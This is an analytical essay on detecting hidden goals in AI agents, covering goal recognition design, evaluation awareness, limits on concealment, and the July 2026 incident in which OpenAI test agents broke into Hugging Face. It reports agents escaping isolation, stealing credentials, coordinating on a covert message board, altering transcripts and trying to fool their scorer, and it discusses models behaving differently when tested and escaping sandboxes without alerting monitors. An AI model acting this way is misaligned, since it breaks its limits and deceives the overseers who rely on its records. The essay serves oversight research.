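In *Goal Recognition Design*, a paper on automated planning, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) study how long an agent can act before its goal becomes clear, and how to modify the environment so that the goal becomes clear sooner. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for either of two different goals. Once an optimal agent has taken more actions than that, its actions fit at most one of the possible goals.

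Suppose an agent wants to open either the sales file or the payroll file, and has these routes:

- Take a broad role → list all buckets → open either file
- Take the sales role → list the sales bucket → open the sales file
- Take the payroll role → list the payroll bucket → open the payroll file

Every route takes three steps. An agent that takes the broad role and lists all the buckets could still be seeking either file, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. If the company abolishes the broad role, the first step reveals the goal and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Both files are still three steps away, which satisfies Keren and colleagues' condition that a redesign should not make any goal harder to reach.

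Suppose the log shows that the agent took a role but not which role. The overseer has to wait until the agent lists a bucket, so the figure is 1. Recording the role's name adds a sensor and brings the figure back to 0.

The figure is higher for agents that may take detours. If an agent may waste two steps, it could take both narrow roles and list both buckets before opening either file, which raises the figure to 4. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) gives a similar example with passengers walking to domestic or international gates. If the passengers take optimal routes, a single barrier cuts the figure from 4 to 0. If they may stray by two steps, the figure is 6 and the same barrier has no effect, but three barriers bring it to 0. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) drops the assumption that agents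 are nearly optimal and reports that redesigned environments made real people's goals easier to recognise.

An agent whose goal is to open both files is harder to audit, because it can finish the assigned job first. The three steps it takes to open the sales file can also begin a plan to open both files, whether or not the broad role exists. Removing the broad role still helps, because an agent that could have opened the payroll right after the sales file must now take the payroll role and list the payroll bucket first. This gives the overseer two warnings before the harm.

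Keren and colleagues' 2019 analysis focuses on agents that behave the same whether or not they are watched. Planning research confirms that agents can mislead observers. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) allows for this by including agents that intentionally depart from their best plan.

Redesigning an environment helps an overseer only if the designer wants transparency. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) points out that people can also redesign an environment to keep goals private.

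### Models that recognise tests

Even a redesigned test environment is a poorer guide to an agent's behaviour if the agent can recognise it as a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. UK AISI published findings on this in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

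That figure counts runs in which the model raised the question, not runs in which it concluded that it was in a test. Other figures can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an earlier UK AISI comparison of two Claude models:

| Model | Mentioned being evaluated unprompted | Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards |
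|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought that awareness had fallen. But asking the model afterwards may prompt a thought it didn't have during the task.

Examining a model's activations does not yet reliably reveal what it is hiding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of six open-weight models. But a classifier may detect a difference between the prompts that doesn't lead the model to think it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. Ten classifiers and two other families of methods for reading activations did not consistently beat chance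 at predicting when the sign would appear. The sign was visible in the output, but an overseer who didn't know the code would not have understood it. Similarly, honest and covert logs can differ by a large V without the overseer knowing which difference to look for.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being evaluated. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing remarks that express this awareness had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

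Two results from November 2026 may explain part of the disagreement. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models faking good behaviour would be expected to do better there. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions.

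peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, which suggests that its good record on tasks built as traps overstates its honesty elsewhere.

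### Judging deployment from test logs

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real jobs but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests, which is a pessimistic use of the Mythos figure. It would misbehave in 0.4% of tests. An auditor who ran 500 tests would expect to see two cases instead of 50, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Clean test logs are therefore weak evidence about deployment unless the auditor can show that the model either didn't recognise the tests or behaves the same when it does. cheema calls the latter evaluation invariance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

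Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 reasoned this way when it tried to attack real people. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models may behave badly more often in tests than in real use, so the rate in a test shouldn't be used to predict the rate in real use.

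More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes simulating how a new model would behave in use, starting from real conversations with identifying details removed. An overseer who reads external telemetry has the advantage of logs from real work, which avoid the problem of artificial settings, although an agent may mistake real work for a test.

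None of this shows that a model has a hidden goal. Tests often look artificial, and a capable model can notice that without having anything to hide. Behaviour can also change for innocent reasons. The line that peralice added indicates that somebody cares how the model does the task, and an honest agent might reasonably take that as a hint not to use shortcuts. To infer concealment, an auditor would need evidence that the model behaves well under observation in order to do something else later, which a difference between two rates doesn't provide.

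### What concealment costs

So far we have assumed that hiding a goal doesn't disadvantage the agent. In practice it usually does, and this is the best reason to think that covert agents won't get close to the theoretical limit of imitating honest behaviour.

UK AISI's December findings include a test of whether models could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes come to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts when escape required the most complex operations. The researchers had asked for the attempts and turned off the model's safeguards, so the test measures its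 ability to escape undetected rather than its inclination to try.

The trend across models is worrying, but the results for complex escapes suggest that extra steps give a monitor more to notice. They also take time, although a software agent can often add a few without anyone minding the delay.

An agent that hides a goal also has to pass up opportunities to pursue it. Bash and colleagues proved that their radio operator can hide only about √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the operator tries to send much more, then as n grows, either the warden almost surely detects the transmission or the receiver can't read it. This is because relative entropy grows with the square of a small departure from normal. If the best possible gap is held at 0.18, the agent that changes permissions in 1% of its actions can make about 1.5 extra changes in 1,000 actions, but only ten times as many, about 15,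 in 100,000.

This limits goals that need many small acts, such as steadily gathering access. It does little against a goal that needs only one act, though an agent that waits for the right job risks having its deployer replace the model or withdraw its permissions first. The agent also has to know what looks normal to the observer. Bash and colleagues' operator must transmit less when it doesn't know how noisy the warden's receiver is, and keeping a monitor's details private may restrict an agent in a similar way.

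Independent records make a goal even harder to hide. V for several records together can't be lower than V for any one of them, because the overseer could always ignore the rest. If four records each contributed an independent 0.0001 nats per action, 2,500 actions would provide as much evidence as 10,000 do with one record. An agent that altered its own transcript would still have to make it consistent with Amazon's log, much as whoever forged the positions of warships had to contend with satellite images.

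But four logs of one command mostly repeat the same evidence. They expose false statements about what the agent did, which a covert agent may not need to make. In the Terraform example, the agent truthfully said that the bucket was live and the reporting program could write to it, so the logs from the tool layer, the operating system, the network and Amazon would all match its message.

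## What telemetry revealed about the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Investigators published accounts on 16 July, 27 July and 26 August, with more evidence each time. Comparing the accounts shows how much an investigator could learn about the agents' motive from records of their actions, although this is a single case and not a designed experiment.

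The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from each other. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### What Hugging Face could see

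Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that software using a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack records, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

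The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion from many short-lived sandboxes. It didn't know which model the system used. It supposed that somebody had either bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none, but both guesses were wrong.

The disclosure doesn't name any goal beyond the intrusion itself. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, which would be useful for theft, sabotage or spying. Schneier (2026) says in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face's logs could have looked much the same in that case.

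### After OpenAI came forward

The two companies identified the agents by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same account. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

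On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes at length. It covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on an outside sandbox that the intruder had taken over as a base, and matched them to its own platform's records. The total is so close to the earlier one that Hugging Face may already have had most of these logs on 16 July. If so, the main new evidence since then was OpenAI's announcement.

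The timeline describes the intrusion as an attempt by "the agent" to cheat on its evaluation by stealing the solutions. Hugging Face presents this as an inference, and behavioural evidence supports it. The recovered logs included submissions to the evaluation, and the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The intruder had wide access but opened only those five datasets, so it probably wasn't after customer data in general.

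But Hugging Face didn't reach this conclusion independently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had said its agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. Knowing about the benchmark made cheating an obvious candidate goal, and we can't tell whether Hugging Face would have thought of it otherwise.

The timeline also wrongly described a single agent. Hundreds of agents had worked through shared infrastructure, including the sandbox whose logs Hugging Face recovered. This made their actions hard to tell apart, as when several agents share one Amazon key. If 700 agents had produced the 17,600 actions, each would have taken only about 25 on average, so the recovered logs probably covered a small part of what the agents did.

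The timing does fit later evidence. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, far more than on any other day. The agents' messages to each other, which Hugging Face did not have, also peaked that day.

### What the transcripts and messages added

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board inside a service that OpenAI used to supply software packages.

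About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Some agents coordinated the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own results because the information would help the rest. An overseer who compared each agent's actions only with its own task would have had trouble explaining these experiments.

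Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

The researchers had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

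| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of these agents were labeled as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

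The next table judges Hugging Face's accounts against this later investigation, which had the most evidence of the three but could also be wrong.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Right that it was an AI agent system, but could not identify the model | Right that OpenAI's models were responsible | Estimated each model's share of the agents |
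| Number of agents | Left open | Wrongly described one agent | About 700 in the attack |
| Coordination | Saw activity across many sandboxes, but had no access to the message board | Missed it, again without the message board | Found coordinators, assignments and shared tools |
| Motive | Named none | Right about cheating, but saw only the theft of solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

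### How much the reasoning contributed

Hugging Face's July timeline was right about the agents' broader goal of passing the test by cheating, but it seems to have been wrong, or at least incomplete, about why they broke in. Their reason matters for predicting what they would do next. An agent that wanted answers should stop once it has them, but these agents carried on even though they could already generate the answers.

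The five datasets couldn't settle the question, because records of earlier attempts at a test might reveal both the solutions and how the scorer works. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent obtained its flag, so the generated flags would have passed. An overseer who knew the real scoring rules, and assumed the agents did too, would have had little reason to consider the motive Wijk and colleagues found.

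The chain of thought revealed this false belief, but the agents' messages might have been enough. In one message, an agent told another that the board already had a candidate flag but that the scorer was strict about how agents got it. Messages are external telemetry, although only OpenAI had these. Wijk and colleagues studied the messages and the reasoning together, so we can't tell from this incident how much the reasoning added. Controlled comparisons of monitors can measure that.

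The researchers' own investigation shows that having the agents' chain of thought is not enough when many transcripts are missing. By early August they had about 285 transcripts, all with the chain of thought, but still couldn't tell how sophisticated the coordination was. Those transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Once they had the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

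Access to the agents' reasoning did not produce agreement about the motive either. OpenAI's technical report, also published on 26 August, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood rejected that emphasis in a statement to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood's explanation seems better supported, because the agents had a way to generate flags well before the attack. The 60 to 30 split is much less certain, because it depends on labels that nobody checked closely.

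Some evidence about why the agents cheated doesn't require reading their reasoning. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This suggests that agents turned to the board when they couldn't solve their tasks honestly. But agents with harder tasks may also have worked longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. In either case, the comparison doesn't show whether the agents were interested in solutions or in the scorer.

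The agents' reasoning was probably fairly candid, since they discussed cheating openly and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might write something different. Candid reasoning can also be vague. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

### Altered transcripts

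Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. These records did not accurately show what the agent had run or what result it had produced. The agents wanted to be able to convince the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately. Their reasoning rarely mentioned deceiving people.

All the alterations the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a careful forgery would be harder to spot. Their search also missed some known cases, so they think the true share is somewhat higher. They learned only during their last visit to OpenAI that agents had succeeded in altering records, because an earlier search for deception had missed it.

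The agents altered records of their actions, the part of a transcript that an overseer relies on when they can't see the reasoning. The agents apparently did not try to change the reasoning in the transcript, so it could help investigators spot the tampering. An overseer without access to that reasoning would need an independent record, such as the receiving service's log.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who believe a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they read. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or its search may have missed these cases. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their report doesn't address the disagreement.

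### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had relevant telemetry long before Hugging Face detected anything. OpenAI's report describes several signs that its staff saw but did not fully understand:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving each other messages in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
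- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by agents made the service crash. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were, and the company resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
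- **17 July:** After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another security alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion the next day.

The responders on 27 June had described the activity correctly, so better recording would not have changed their decision. They also didn't need to know the agents' motive, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and a rule to stop the run if they communicated at all would have been enough. But warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts led to no incident, so outsiders can't judge how many harmless runs such a rule would have stopped.

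OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Another OpenAI system reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tried. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests knowing what had happened, and its report gives no false-alarm rates for either system.

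### Objections to the terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and approved the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside those dates, and the questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public.

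Critics commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to all of these limits. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as America's transport accident investigators. Another commenter defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had invited the team back twice and provided more data.

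Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This could have softened the report's tone, but its findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

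The critics' objection to using AI for the analysis is more serious. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of its agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The researchers did not catch it lying but aren't confident that they would have. A commenter asked whether they could have used another company's model, which would at least have reduced the risk that the model doing the analysis shared the agents' biases.

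The team also couldn't query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the team couldn't test their account of the motive, for example by telling the agents how the scorer really worked and seeing whether they still attacked. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The report does not say which model was tested.
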